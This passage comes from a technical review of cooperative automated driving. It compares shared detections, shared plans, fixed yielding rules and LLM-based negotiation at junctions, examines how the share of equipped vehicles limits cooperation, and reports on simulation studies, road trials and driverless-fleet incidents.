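With A to D as the driving scores from the four runs, C − A is the gain from sharing detections alone and B − A is the gain from sharing plans alone. The larger gain shows whether hidden road users or unknown plans are the larger problem in those scenarios. If D − A, the gain from sharing both, is smaller than the sum of the separate gains, each kind of message partly substitutes for the other, for instance because tracking a car for longer also makes its next move easier to predict.

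D − A could also be larger than the sum. Consider the ego vehicle at the side road again, with a truck blocking part of its view and one visible car approaching. It can pull out only if no one is coming behind the truck and the visible car will not speed up, so it needs both a report that the hidden stretch is empty and the visible car's commitment not to speed up. If many encounters are like this, A, B and C will have similar scores, D will have a much higher one, and the question of which problem is larger will have no useful answer.

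The experiment would need several controls to be meaningful. All four versions should receive status messages, because a plan also reveals its sender's position and would otherwise get credit for uncovering hidden cars. All four should use the same yielding order, and ideally the team would run the whole experiment both with and without it. Version A should also have a good learned predictor, so that plans are compared with a competent forecast rather than an assumption of constant speed.

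This experiment could use CoSel almost unchanged. Li and colleagues trained its predictor with roadside detections, messages from other cars and individual plans randomly withheld, so the training already covered most of the combinations. Running enough routes would be harder. With 85 routes, the estimated gain from roadside detections was uncertain by about 7.6 points either way. That uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of routes, so narrowing it to 2 points would take about 14 times as many, or some 1,200.

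The mix of simulated scenarios would still have to be based on real-world data. Researchers could report the four scores separately for encounters with a blocked view and encounters in the open, then weight them by how often each kind occurs in traffic. Official crash statistics do not separate the two, so someone would first have to count them from crash investigations or roadside recordings of near misses.

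## Does negotiation do better than a fixed yielding rule?

The four-version experiment keeps the yielding order constant, but researchers disagree about how to set that order. Once cars share their positions and plans, a common rule such as "earliest arrival goes first" may resolve most conflicts without negotiation. Supporters of negotiation reply that such a rule ignores most of what matters at a particular junction. Much of their recent work uses large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, so cars can negotiate in ordinary sentences.

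### An order that each car computes for itself

A shared yielding rule prevents the deadlock in which two cautious planners each yield to the other, because every car runs the same calculation on the same numbers. Suppose four connected automated vehicles broadcast that they could reach a crossing in 3.0, 3.2, 3.2 and 4.1 s. Each car sorts these times, breaks the tie using fixed vehicle numbers and gets the same order, so the first car can go without sending a request or waiting for an answer.

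The yielding order in CoSel, the selection system from the previous section, shows what a fixed yielding rule needs in practice. Li and colleagues treat two cars as in conflict if their paths come close together and neither car is following the other. The cars also broadcast the next points on their routes, so others can tell that a car will turn before it starts to. A pair keeps its order until the conflict is over. Otherwise, a car that slowed for a pedestrian could lose its priority to one that had already braked to let it through, and the two might swap priority repeatedly. The order lapses early if the car with priority cannot move for about four seconds.

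A rule based on arrival times ignores everything else, which added 2 s of delay in the three-car example. Now suppose the first car to arrive is due to turn into a full street, while the second has a clear road ahead. Letting the second car go first would not delay the first, but the rule makes both wait until the time-out. Engineers can add exceptions for full streets and slow trailers, but only for situations they foresee. The rule also gives manufacturers a reason to make their cars speed up on the approach.

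The rule also works poorly for lane changes. If two cars are side by side and each wants the other's lane, they reach the conflict at the same time, and ordinary traffic rules require both to yield. A tie-break determines which car moves first, but the other car still has to drop back, and the cars behind it have to leave room.

### How CoLMDriver's cars negotiate

*CoLMDriver* replaces the fixed order with a conversation. The process has five steps:

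1. In each car, a model that handles images and text proposes an intention, such as going straight and slowing down.
2. The cars broadcast their planned positions. The software links any two cars whose plans come too close, and all cars connected by such links form a group. If the new group shares a member with an earlier one, the two merge.
3. The cars in a group take turns. Each car's language model receives the group's positions, speeds and intentions, along with the conversation so far. It then writes a short message with the car's own action, a request or a reply.
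4. An evaluator, running on a random car in the group, summarises the conversation as one intention per car. Each car's planner turns its intention into future positions. A language model judges whether all the cars are willing to carry out the plan, and formulas score the plan's safety and efficiency.
5. If a score is too low, the evaluator's criticism goes into the next round. There are at most three rounds.

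A separate, faster planner steers and brakes throughout, guided by the latest intention. The negotiating model is the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. It had no special training for driving, so in principle carmakers would not have to agree on a common model.

The team tested the system on its own benchmark, InterDrive, in the CARLA simulator. The ten scenario types are four crossings, four merges and two lane changes. Two to eight test cars drive routes that largely overlap. For comparison, the team built a version that sets the passing order from traffic rules. The table gives the success rate, then the driving score, for tests without other traffic. The task counts are the ones that fit the published averages.

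| Scenarios | Tasks | Rule-based order | Negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing | 18 | 72% / 80.1 | 72% / 82.1 |
| Merging | 20 | 90% / 94.4 | 92% / 98.3 |
| Lane changing | 8 | 25% / 34.4 | 50% / 59.2 |
| All, as published | 46 | 72% / 78.4 | 80% / 88.5 |

The paper's headline claim is an 11% higher success rate. That is a relative gain from 72% to 80%, or eight percentage points, which is about four of the 46 tasks. The overall figures for negotiation do not match the group figures. For all six other systems in the paper's results, the overall driving score equals the average of the three groups, weighted by their 18, 20 and 8 tasks. For CoLMDriver, that average is 85.1 instead of 88.5, and the success rate calculated the same way is 77% instead of 80%. Its success rate would then be about five percentage points higher than the rule's.

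The negotiating cars succeeded no more often at crossings than cars following the fixed yielding rule, although crossings are where the order in which cars go matters most obviously. Their clearest advantage was in the eight lane-change tasks, where they succeeded in four and the rule-following cars did in two.

The team also tested the system with parts removed. Without any negotiation, the cars succeeded in 13% of tasks, so the rule alone accounts for most of the improvement to 80%. When all cars talked to one another instead of in groups, they kept stopping and completed only 10% of their routes. With groups but no evaluator, they succeeded in 65% of tasks, which is worse than the rule, so negotiation needed the evaluator to beat it. Much of the evaluator's feedback comes from checking the cars' planned positions for collisions and progress, which software could do without a conversation.

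These results also assume that the language models answer instantly. When the team included the real computing time in the merging tasks, the driving score fell by 6.6%, to about 92. The rule-based version scored 94.4 on the same tasks without delay. The comparison doesn't include its score with delay, but sorting a few arrival times takes almost no time.

### The rule-based comparison on MDrive

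Coscoy's team ran both versions of CoLMDriver on the MDrive benchmark. Each cell gives the driving score, then the success rate, as Li and colleagues reprint them.

| Group | Rule-based version | Negotiating version |
|---|---|---|
| InterDrive (46 scenarios) | 83.8 / 75.1% | 85.3 / 76.9% |
| Interaction (112 scenarios) | 66.7 / 53.7% | 67.9 / 51.9% |
| V2XPnP (67 scenarios) | 77.9 / 73.1% | 78.3 / 75.4% |
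| Mean of the three groups | 76.1 / 67.3% | 77.2 / 68.1% |

On InterDrive, the negotiator's lead in success rate was less than two percentage points, compared with the eight its designers reported. Over all groups the lead was 0.8 points, and if every scenario counts equally, the two versions have nearly the same success rate, about 64%.

The Interaction group only weakly supports Coscoy and colleagues' finding that negotiation does harm in complex and dense traffic. The negotiator's success rate there was 1.8 points lower than the rule's, or about two scenarios, while its driving score was 1.2 points higher. With 112 scenarios per version, chance alone could produce a difference of more than ten points if the outcomes were independent. The rule-based version also did worse than the single-vehicle planner TCP in this group, so most of the negotiator's deficit against TCP probably comes from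 the driving software it shares with the rule-based version.

CoSel's planner shows how much that software matters. Without exchanging messages, it succeeded in 78.8% of the InterDrive scenarios, slightly more than the negotiating cars, even though InterDrive's designers built the scenarios to make negotiation useful.

### Why conversation could do harm in dense traffic

The most obvious possible cause is the time negotiation takes. *CoLMIN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured a baseline in which language models took 8.06 s on average to negotiate. At 8 m/s, a car covers 64 m in that time, and CoLMDriver's radio range in the tests was 70 m. Two cars that started negotiating as soon as they came within range could reach the crossing before they had agreed. Protocols with fixed message formats aim to finish within a second.

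Dense traffic also makes the groups larger. If car A's plan conflicts with B's, B's with C's and C's with D's, all four join one conversation, although A and D may never cross paths. Because CoLMDriver merges new groups with old ones, almost every car near a busy junction could end up in the same group. The cars speak in turn, so a round among eight cars needs four times as many messages as a round between two, and the first speaker's description of the traffic may be out of date by the end of the round.

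Negotiation may also fail to produce an agreement. The baseline that Huang and colleagues measured reached a valid consensus in only 34% of negotiations. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) reports agreement rates of about 30% when both sides had aggressive objectives, and much higher rates when both aimed to be fair. Knowing more about traffic did not always help the models agree, since removing that knowledge raised agreement from 55% to 70% in one mixed pairing. A fixed rule sets the order in which cars go whatever their objectives, provided they obey it.

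Results from an earlier system, by contrast, favour negotiation. In *Towards Interactive and Learnable Cooperative Driving Automation* (2024), a negotiation module for language models helped most at intersections, where conflicts were most frequent. It also helped at merges, but there was little for it to resolve on motorways. The experiment compared negotiation with no negotiation, not with a fixed yielding rule, so much of the benefit may have come from having any passing order at all, which CoLMDriver's results show can bring a large gain. The paper also reports that language models could not remove every conflict, even with clear information about the scene and methods for judging safety, and it describes the remaining risk as unacceptable for real traffic.

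### CoLMIN: several plans per round

Huang and colleagues argue that negotiations fail in earlier systems because each car proposes a single plan per round, then sticks to it and leaves the others to adapt. In one of their examples, a car turning left and a car going straight each plan for the other to yield, and the negotiation stalls.

In CoLMIN, the language model writes several candidate plans per round, each covering all the cars involved. The evaluator gives each plan a total score:

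score = 0.5 × safety + 0.2 × efficiency + 0.3 × consensus

The negotiation ends when a plan scores at least 0.85. If no plan does so within three rounds, the cars adopt the best one so far. After a round in which every plan scores below 0.85, a module suggests improvements, such as yielding or changing speed. In longer negotiations, another module checks the history for signs that a car is repeating itself or overstating its case, and advises that car to consider alternatives.

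| Average per negotiation | Baseline | CoLMIN |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 2.52 | 1.90 |
| Reached a valid consensus | 33.9% | 86.3% |
| Overconfident cars | 2.08 | 1.37 |
| Time | 8.06 s | 9.51 s |

Agreement became far more common but took longer, because each round lasted about 5 s instead of 3.2 s. Total inference time over a test run still fell slightly, from 31.7 s for CoLMDriver to 29.7 s for CoLMIN, probably because CoLMIN's cars negotiated less often.

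Better agreement brought only a modest improvement in driving. Without other traffic, CoLMIN's driving score on the InterDrive scenarios was 90.1, compared with CoLMDriver's published 88.5, and its success rate was 81%, compared with 80%. CoLMDriver's group results imply an average score of 85.1, which would widen CoLMIN's lead to five points. With pedestrians, cyclists and other traffic, CoLMIN scored 78.9 to CoLMDriver's 77.1 and succeeded in 67% of tasks, compared with 63%. In the worst failure that Huang and colleagues describe, a run timed out after 4% of the route.

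The scoring formula helps explain why cars can agree on a plan that performs poorly. A plan that is perfectly safe and acceptable to every car needs an efficiency score of only 0.25 to reach the 0.85 threshold. The final plans averaged 0.93 for safety, 0.85 for consensus and 0.20 for efficiency, and when the cars carried them out, the measured efficiency was 0.16. By CoLMIN's own measure, the cars mostly agreed on safe but slow plans. The average total score is about 0.76, which is hard to reconcile with 86% of negotiations reaching the threshold, so the convergence rate may instead count any plan that all the cars accept.

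It is also uncertain how much the extra plans contributed. In the test that adds CoLMIN's parts one by one, multiple plans raised the driving score from 70.2 to 77.3. But the scores for the multiple-plan version match those published for CoLMDriver, which uses one plan per car and no evaluator. A separate test on five difficult scenarios is more informative. The driving score rose from 52.9 with one candidate plan to 66.9 with two and 80.1 with three, and a fourth added almost nothing.

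CoLMIN's comparisons do not include a fixed rule. Its driving score without traffic was almost 12 points higher than the rule-based result in the CoLMDriver paper, but at crossings it succeeded in only one more task, 14 of 18 instead of 13. In its main worked example, two of four cars want to change lanes and two want to go straight. After several rounds of negotiation, the cars going straight pass first and the others follow. The ordinary rule that a car changing lanes yields to traffic already in the lane would have produced the same order without negotiation.

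### What cars put into words

Language may be useful even if the cars do not bargain. In *LangCoop* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), cars send each other messages that give the sender's position and speed, followed by short descriptions of the scene, nearby road users, the car's goal and what it intends to do. The receiving car's model uses the message and its own camera image to choose a speed and a turning curvature. In one run, a car that had planned to continue slowed down after the car ahead sent a message that it would slow for an intersection.

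The team tested ten CARLA scenarios with two cars each, driven by OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini model:

| Message | Size | Driving score, car 1 | Driving score, car 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Camera image | 43.1 KB | 15.3 | 31.3 |
| Text | 1.8 KB | 35.1 | 42.8 |
| Image and text | 44.9 KB | 33.1 | 48.8 |

Text was much more useful than the image and took up 4% as much space. Existing messages for sharing plans are smaller still. The intent messages in the Mcity merge test were 51 bytes, about 1/35 the size of LangCoop's text, and a message with a complete ten-second trajectory was 329 bytes. Gao and colleagues did not test the scene description and the statement of intent separately, so we can't tell from the scores which one helped.

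The low scores mainly reflect how badly the models drove. Telling the model to avoid collisions improved its driving substantially, which suggests that it did not reliably follow even this basic rule without being told. The choice of model also made a large difference. The second car scored 72.1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 19.0 with Meta's Llama 3.2. Both models are now old, as is the one that negotiates in CoLMDriver and CoLMIN. A stronger model might negotiate better, although it would have to run quickly enough in a car. Size alone did not help in CoLMDriver's lane-change tasks, where the score stayed at 59 when Huang and colleagues replaced the 3-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one.

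Cars on real roads would also have to negotiate with cars running other companies' software. When Gao and colleagues paired a car run by GPT-4o-mini with one run by Google's Gemini, communication raised both cars' scores by more than 30 points. When they paired it with a car run by Llama, the GPT-4o-mini car gained 35 points and the Llama car gained only one.

Researchers met a related problem before they used language models for driving. *Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* (2020) simulated a zipper merge, where cars from two lanes take turns joining one, on a road layout taken from satellite images. Simple rule-based drivers could not handle all the complexities of the merge. A driver trained by trial and error among them did better, but adapted too closely to their habits. The researchers therefore combined the rule-based drivers with self-play, in which the learner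 practises with earlier versions of itself. A negotiator that has met only copies of itself, like the cars in CoLMDriver's tests, might be similarly unprepared for unfamiliar drivers.

### Changing only the conflict rule

MDrive's pair of CoLMDriver runs comes closest to a fair comparison, because both versions share the same driving software. A decisive test would go further and give every version the same planner and the same messages, including each car's plan, so that only the method of choosing the order differs. It would need at least four versions:

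- The cars receive one another's plans but have no agreed order.
- Each car computes the order of arrival.
- Each car computes the order with the lowest total delay.
- The cars negotiate, and the simulation continues to run while the language models think.

The third version matters because cars may not need to negotiate to find a better order. If every car has the same set of plans and runs the same search program, each can find the same efficient order independently. The tree search that Xu and colleagues developed for intersections takes about 0.1 s. Negotiation would have to beat this version to show that it adds something. It could do so if the cars exchange facts that standard messages leave out, such as a full side street, or if they have different interests, so that no single measure of delay suits them all.

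Researchers should then gradually raise the number of cars, from one conflicting pair to a full junction. If negotiation does harm in dense traffic, the success rate of negotiating cars should fall faster than that of cars following a computed crossing order. Repeating each run with instant answers from the language models would show whether response time is the cause. If the gap remained, large groups and failed agreements would be likelier causes.

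The test would also have to be much larger than existing ones. At success rates near 50%, measuring a difference to within two percentage points takes almost 5,000 scenarios per version if the outcomes are independent. Running all versions on the same scenarios would reduce that number. Some of the scenarios should come from people who did not design the rules, because an engineer who has seen the full side street in advance can easily write an exception for it.

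## How much does cooperation help when most vehicles cannot take part?

Negotiation and a shared yielding order both work only if the other car takes part, and for many years most vehicles on the road will not. The penetration rate, the share of vehicles that can cooperate, therefore affects every proposal for what cars should exchange, but some much more than others.

### Detections, plans and agreements at 10% and 40%

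When two cars' paths cross in traffic where a fraction p of vehicles, mixed in at random, has the necessary equipment, the ego vehicle can benefit only if it is equipped. Any equipped observer that detects the other car can share the detection, so the other car needs no radio. But only the other car can share its own plan, so it must be equipped too. An agreement also needs both cars, and a coordinator can set the order of four cars only if all four comply.

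| What the ego vehicle needs | Chance | At 10% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A roadside unit's detection of the other car | p | 10% | 40% |
| A detection from at least one of five vehicles that see the other car | p × (1 − (1 − p)⁵) | 4% | 37% |
| The other car's plan | p² | 1% | 16% |
| An agreement with the other car | p² | 1% | 16% |
| A coordinated order for four cars, one from each road | p⁴ | 0.01% | 2.6% |

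The odds are better for a driver who has already bought the equipment. When 10% of vehicles are equipped, that driver's car could get a detection from at least one of the five bystanders 41% of the time, but could negotiate with the other car only 10% of the time.

Plan sharing and agreements have the same odds in the table, but plan sharing could spread sooner. A human-driven car with a radio can broadcast limits on its motion, as one did at Mcity, whereas an agreement also requires a vehicle that will change how it drives.

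Random mixing is a simplification. Driverless taxis gather in a few districts, so the share of pairs that can negotiate on one street at night may be far above the city's average. Incompatible systems lower that share. If two companies each supply 20% of the cars and their cars cannot communicate with each other, 8% of random pairs can negotiate instead of 16%.

### Two planners on one edge server

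A coordinator can rearrange the automated cars among themselves and leave human drivers their usual right of way. Klimke and colleagues used this principle for their system at a T-junction without traffic lights in Ulm, Germany. Roadside cameras, radar and lidar detect all vehicles, including those without radios. The edge server has the automated cars' intended routes but not the human drivers', so it treats any route that causes a conflict as possible for a human driver.

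The team compared two planners. The optimising planner runs five times a second:

1. It starts from its previous list of priorities and tries adding to it. Each entry names two automated cars and which of them goes first.
2. For every candidate list, it predicts how all the vehicles would move over the next 15 s. One small neural network estimates how drivers accelerate, and another, trained on recordings of real German intersections, estimates whether a driver on the side road will take a gap.
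3. It discards lists that lead to a collision, and lists that work only if a human driver makes a particular choice.
4. It scores the rest and keeps the best.

The score adds up each vehicle's speed over the prediction period, as a fraction of the speed limit, and subtracts one second for every priority on the list. A car that drives at half the limit for ten seconds adds five seconds. Human-driven cars count as much as automated ones.

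The other planner learned by trial and error in simulated traffic, a method called reinforcement learning. Its input is a graph in which each vehicle is a node and each possible conflict is a link. A human-driven car starts with links to every car it might meet, and the software removes the unneeded ones once it is clear which way the driver is turning. The planner then outputs an acceleration for each automated car.

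In *Automatic Intersection Management in Mixed Traffic*, Klimke, Völz and Buchholz (2023) trained this planner with a reward for the speed of both human-driven and automated cars. It learned to stop automated cars on the main road far back from the junction so that human drivers from the side road could cross without meeting any traffic. To discourage this, they added a penalty for a stationary front car, which increases with the car's distance from the stop line.

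### Simulated traffic at different shares

That 2023 study simulated a four-way crossing of a major and a minor road at five levels of traffic. The learned planner let more vehicles through with nearly every increase in the share of automated cars, but an order-of-arrival rule adapted to mixed traffic did not. In heavy traffic with 20% automated cars, the order-of-arrival rule sometimes let slightly fewer vehicles through than ordinary priority rules, probably because an automated car that gives way also holds up the human drivers behind it, while the car it yields to may still have to wait for another vehicle.

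With the learned planner, human drivers' delay fell almost as much as that of the automated cars, presumably because a driver stuck behind an automated car on the side road can also leave sooner. With the order-of-arrival rule, human drivers benefited little even when most traffic was automated. Both methods slightly slowed traffic on the major road, except that the learned planner caused no net slowdown there when every car was automated.

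The later comparison by Klimke and colleagues used a more realistic simulator, which ran the same driving software as one of their real cars. It covered 480 starting situations at the Ulm junction, with up to eight vehicles each. The baseline cars were automated and received the roadside detections but followed the priority rules. This made the baseline strong and separated the effect of sharing detections from the effect of changing who goes first. In fully automated traffic, the baseline cars stopped only moderately less often than human-driven ones, despite their much better view of the junction. Both planners eliminated most of the remaining stops on the side road, so changing who went first helped more than seeing the other cars sooner.

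When half the cars had human drivers, the planners changed the order in only about a third of the situations, compared with the vast majority in fully automated traffic. Many manoeuvres became impossible because they involved a human driver with right of way. The simulation probably understates the benefit somewhat, because no new cars arrived after the first ones. A side-road car could wait for a handful of cars to pass, which is not an option on a busy road.

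The gains in efficiency reduced safety margins. The margin was the time between one vehicle leaving the conflict zone and the next entering it, and a situation counted as critical if this time fell below one second.

| Method | Critical situations, all cars automated | Critical situations, half automated |
|---|---|---|
| Priority rules with shared detections | 3.8% | 18.5% |
| Learned planner | 7.3% | 19.6% |
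| Optimising planner | 35.1% | 26.7% |

The optimising planner's result is unsurprising because it treats a gap of zero seconds as safe. The team plans to increase the gap. The planner is also more efficient than the learned planner partly because it is less cautious. The learned planner's figures in mixed traffic are close to the baseline's, and it saved time there as well.

### Thirty-seven runs in public traffic

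The road tests at the Ulm junction used three automated cars among ordinary traffic. One drove along the main road with right of way, another approached from the opposite direction to turn left, and the third was turning right out of the side road. Under the priority rules, the two turning cars have to wait for the first. If the first slows down a little, both can turn at the same time.

The team drove this scene five times under the priority rules, 12 times with the optimising planner and 20 times with the learned one. With either planner, each turning car saved about 7 s, and the car that gave way rarely lost more than 2 s. The three cars averaged about 27 km/h, compared with less than 18 km/h under the priority rules.

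The planners saved the three cars a net total of about 12 s, which is a large saving, using real radios and sensors with human drivers nearby. But safety drivers had steered the cars to the junction so that they would arrive together. If 10% of cars were equipped, all three cars would be equipped in one such meeting in a thousand, and the average saving per meeting would be about a hundredth of a second, ignoring meetings in which only two could cooperate. The team reports no safety margins for the road runs because the three cars used different driving software that the team had not fully tuned to meet the assigned times.

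The other public-road trial provides less evidence. Mizdrak and colleagues sent roadside trajectories to two automated cars at a junction with traffic lights in Braunschweig. The cars braked gently, at no more than 1.39 m/s², and their passengers did not notice when control passed to the roadside and back. The team considered a comparison with uncoordinated driving impossible in a live trial, so the results do not show whether coordination saved time. The five baseline runs in Ulm suggest that a rough comparison is feasible.

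### Roundabouts, narrow roads and other junctions

Mertens and Buchholz extended the optimising planner to simulator maps of 13 real sites: five intersections with either main and side roads or priority to the right, seven roundabouts and a road narrowing. They ran 316 situations for a minute each at 11 shares of automated cars, for about 290 hours of simulated traffic. When a vehicle left, the software put it back on its road to keep traffic dense.

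The simplest method compared gives each automated car information about which other automated cars will not cross its path, and changes nothing else. Without this information, a car has to assume the worst-case route for every other vehicle. Another method lets automated cars go in order of arrival. The full optimiser predicts the outcome of up to 100 sets of priorities, and a faster version uses a small neural network to rank cars by urgency. The times in the table, in seconds, are calculated from the published ratios.

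| Method | Average wait, 40% automated | Average wait, 100% automated | Extra vehicles per hour, 40% | Extra vehicles per hour, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cooperation | 4.6 s | 5.1 s | – | – |
| Routes only | 4.3 s | 3.9 s | 1% | 7% |
| Order of arrival | 4.1 s | 2.4 s | 2% | 18% |
| Urgency ranking | 4.0 s | 2.2 s | 3% | 18% |
| Full optimiser | 4.0 s | 1.8 s | 3% | 19% |

When 40% of vehicles could cooperate, the full optimiser cut waiting time by 13%. More than half of that reduction came from knowing routes alone, the simplest form of intent sharing, which involves no negotiation or orders. Letting vehicles go in order of arrival added about four percentage points, and searching for a better order added only about two more. The choice between a simple rule and an optimised order therefore hardly matters until most cars can take part.

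The optimiser's gains were roughly proportional to the share of vehicle pairs that could cooperate. When 40% of vehicles could cooperate, 16% of random pairs could, and the optimiser achieved a fifth of its full saving in waiting time and about a sixth of its full gain in throughput. Two data points with rounded figures cannot establish a rule, but if the pattern held down to 10% of vehicles, the optimiser would save about 0.03 s of waiting time per vehicle.

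The first row shows that, without cooperation, vehicles waited longer when every car was automated than when 40% were. The automated cars' software and the model of human drivers accept different gaps, so part of the time cooperation saves at 100% automation may be delay that automated cars add when they don't cooperate.

Roundabouts benefited most. At high shares of cooperating vehicles, throughput rose by up to 30% and waiting time fell to a fifth of its former level. At the road narrowing, no reordering could raise throughput, because a continuous stream from the side with priority already uses the road fully. The optimiser alternated the two sides, which cut the average wait by about 10%, but fewer cars got through and more had to stop.

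Mertens and Buchholz found no loss of safety from cooperation. The share of encounters with less than a second between vehicles was 0.2% without cooperation and 0.1% with it at 40% automation. Every method depends on predicting what human drivers will do. When checked against recordings over ten seconds, the prediction model got the crossing order right in 84% of scenes at intersections and 78% at roundabouts. The simulator contained no cyclists or pedestrians. Roadside sensors covered every site, so the results describe junctions that already have this equipment.

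Cities can also spend money on retiming their traffic lights, whatever vehicles their residents drive. *Signal Timing Optimization for Mixed Connected Automated Traffic* (2025) calculates that delay at a signal falls steadily as the share of connected automated cars grows, but that better signal timing can reduce delay more than a higher share can, especially in moderate to heavy traffic.

### Merging among drivers who do not answer

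A ramp merge needs less cooperation than a crossing in one respect, because a single automated car on the main road can open a gap for a driver on the ramp who has no radio. In simulations of such mixed traffic, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *HCOMC*, combined cooperative control of the automated cars with models of human drivers on a two-lane highway with an on-ramp. Across different traffic densities and penetration rates, they report safer and faster merging, smoother traffic and lower fuel use than with the comparison methods.

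Real drivers might learn that automated cars give way, but simulated drivers follow formulas for car-following and lane changes and don't learn this unless a researcher adds it. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites a field experiment by Soni and colleagues in which people accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when they interacted with an automated car. Soni and colleagues attributed this to people exploiting the car's defensive driving. The paper also cites Millard-Ball's game-theoretic argument that if a car always yields, the best move for everyone around it is to take the gap, whatever anyone else does, so exploitation should spread as such cars become common.

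The evidence is mixed. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews work in which drivers could exploit automated cars by merging abruptly in front of them, and aggressive drivers were more inclined to do so. It also covers a study that doubted this and held that people respond to how much they trust the technology, not to how the car drives. Several studies agree that people follow automated cars more closely, but the two reviews disagree about whether people then drive more or less steadily.

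If human drivers do exploit automated cars that yield, then yielding without an agreement is less promising. An automated car that opens a gap for one driver may have three cut in. Negotiation would not prevent this, because the cars that cut in have no radio. The automated car could yield less predictably or keep smaller gaps, but this would somewhat reduce its safety margin or comfort.

Automated cars can also merge without sending messages. *An Evolutionary Game-Theoretic Merging Decision-Making Considering Social Acceptance for Autonomous Driving* (2025) simulated a merging car that accelerates to test how main-road drivers react, estimates how cautious or aggressive each one is, and then merges in front of a cautious one. The cautious drivers kept 2 s behind the car ahead on average, and the aggressive ones 1 s. When all the drivers were aggressive, the car kept slowing down until it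 merged. The method puts the burden of the merge on the most patient driver present.

Cooperation within a fleet might also make other drivers worse off. *Social impact of CAVs* (2024), which simulated route choice rather than merging, found that a small fleet coordinating to minimise its own travel time can gain while human drivers lose. The Ulm planners avoid this by counting everyone's delay, but a private operator need not do the same.

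### The case for sending no messages

Some of these results support the more radical position that driverless cars should not need messages at all. Pedestrians, cyclists and old cars will be on the road without transmitters for decades, so a driverless car has to drive safely around road users that send it no messages. A car that can do this, the argument goes, can handle other driverless cars in the same way. Messages would then only save some time, and very little at low penetration rates. Every radio also costs money and adds an input that can fail.

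Cars also communicate through their movement. Edging forward signals an intention to go, and in the merging simulation above, a car accelerated to see how others would respond. Human drivers settle most conflicts this way.

One weakness of the argument is that driving safely without messages can be slow. The car behind the delivery truck can always creep forward until it sees the road, and the Ulm baseline cars could always wait their turn. The argument also doesn't address hidden road users who break the rules. If a driver runs a red light behind a queue of vehicles, even a careful car may learn of the danger too late. Roadside detection is then useful to the first equipped car that arrives, whatever share of vehicles is equipped. The argument is therefore strong against negotiation and central coordination in today's traffic, but weaker against roadside perception.

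### Driverless fleets in late 2026

Commercial fleets offer some evidence of how much a car can do in traffic that mostly cannot cooperate. AVIA (2025), the American industry association whose members include Waymo, Zoox and Aurora, reported that its members' vehicles had driven more than 145 million miles autonomously on US public roads. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had cars in 15 US cities by August 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

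It is harder to establish how much these cars communicate with one another on the road. AVIA's count comes from a letter to the US Department of Transportation, which had asked for research ideas to support nationwide deployment. The association asked for a national safety data repository, regulatory waivers and pilot programmes, help for domestic suppliers and research on wheelchair access, but did not mention V2X. If the industry saw radio cooperation as a condition for growth, the association would probably have raised it there. Still, this omission is weak evidence, and it does not show that no member uses V2X.

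The fleets have also had trouble on freeways, where merging matters most. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, reports that in November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered Waymo to suspend all freeway service in the state after one of its cars failed to recognise a highway patrol blockade on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. According to Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the company then suspended interstate driving nationwide and recalled its cars for a software update, citing problems with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where a person directs traffic. For now, Waymo's taxis provide no new evidence about freeway merges.

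A message could have ordered the car to stop, which SAE calls prescriptive cooperation. But police officers will not always have a transmitter, so the cars still need to understand a hand signal or a line of patrol cars.

#### Cars that block each other

Driverless cars have also got stuck with one another. On 6 December 2025, three empty Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. According to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, the company told reporters that two of them had touched at low speed during a multi-point turn. The third came down the hill and could not get past. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025) adds that residents could not get out. KTVU also describes several Waymos stopping traffic in both directions elsewhere in the city when one had trouble entering a garage.

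In California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness*, the technology expert Banafa attributes the standoff to cars that each act independently to stay safe and follow rigid rules, which can make them hesitate when several meet. This resembles the deadlock between two cautious planners, but Banafa is diagnosing it as an outsider. Sharing planned paths might have prevented the contact during the turn, but once the two cars had stopped, the third had nowhere to go, and messages would not have changed that.

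All three cars belonged to one company, which could let its vehicles coordinate through its own network without any public standard. Cars from different companies can't rely on such a network. In November 2026, a Waymo in Austin turned into the wrong lane and left a Tesla Cybercab, a driverless taxi from a rival operator, stuck between two Waymos, according to *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026). To resolve such a conflict by radio, the two companies would need a common message format and a reason to trust each other's cars.

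These incidents are anecdotes that attract attention because they are strange, and nobody can calculate from viral videos how often they happen. They do show that sensors and courteous driving do not always determine which vehicle moves first.

Fortune (2025) reports that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some Waymos stopped before intersections and others in the middle of them, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Waymo paused its service from Saturday evening to Sunday afternoon. A roadside coordinator would have been little help unless it had its own backup power.

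### What counts as a connected car

Official support for V2X has been uneven. The Federal Communications Commission proposed cutting the US radio band for V2X from 75 MHz to 30 MHz. A government filing published by NTIA, the agency that manages federal use of the spectrum, warned that the cut would severely limit the amount and type of messages, and that cooperative automated driving would probably need the whole band. The commission made the cut in 2020.

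The Department of Transportation later drew up a national deployment plan. In January 2024 the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, complained that the plan did not make clear whether V2X meant direct radio between vehicles in the dedicated band or any technology that connects them, including services over the mobile phone network.

The penetration rate depends on which cars count as connected. If any car with a mobile data connection counts, the rate is already high, but most of these cars cannot share their perception or planned trajectories with nearby vehicles at a junction. If only cars with direct radio count, the rate is much lower. Cars that only send their position should also be counted separately from cars that can negotiate a merge, because the benefit at a given penetration rate is calculated differently for each.

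Mizdrak and colleagues write that cooperative systems are still uncommon on the road, and that most of those deployed share only information or intent. They describe their two-car trial as the first in which roadside equipment prescribed trajectories on public roads.

### Road trials by penetration rate

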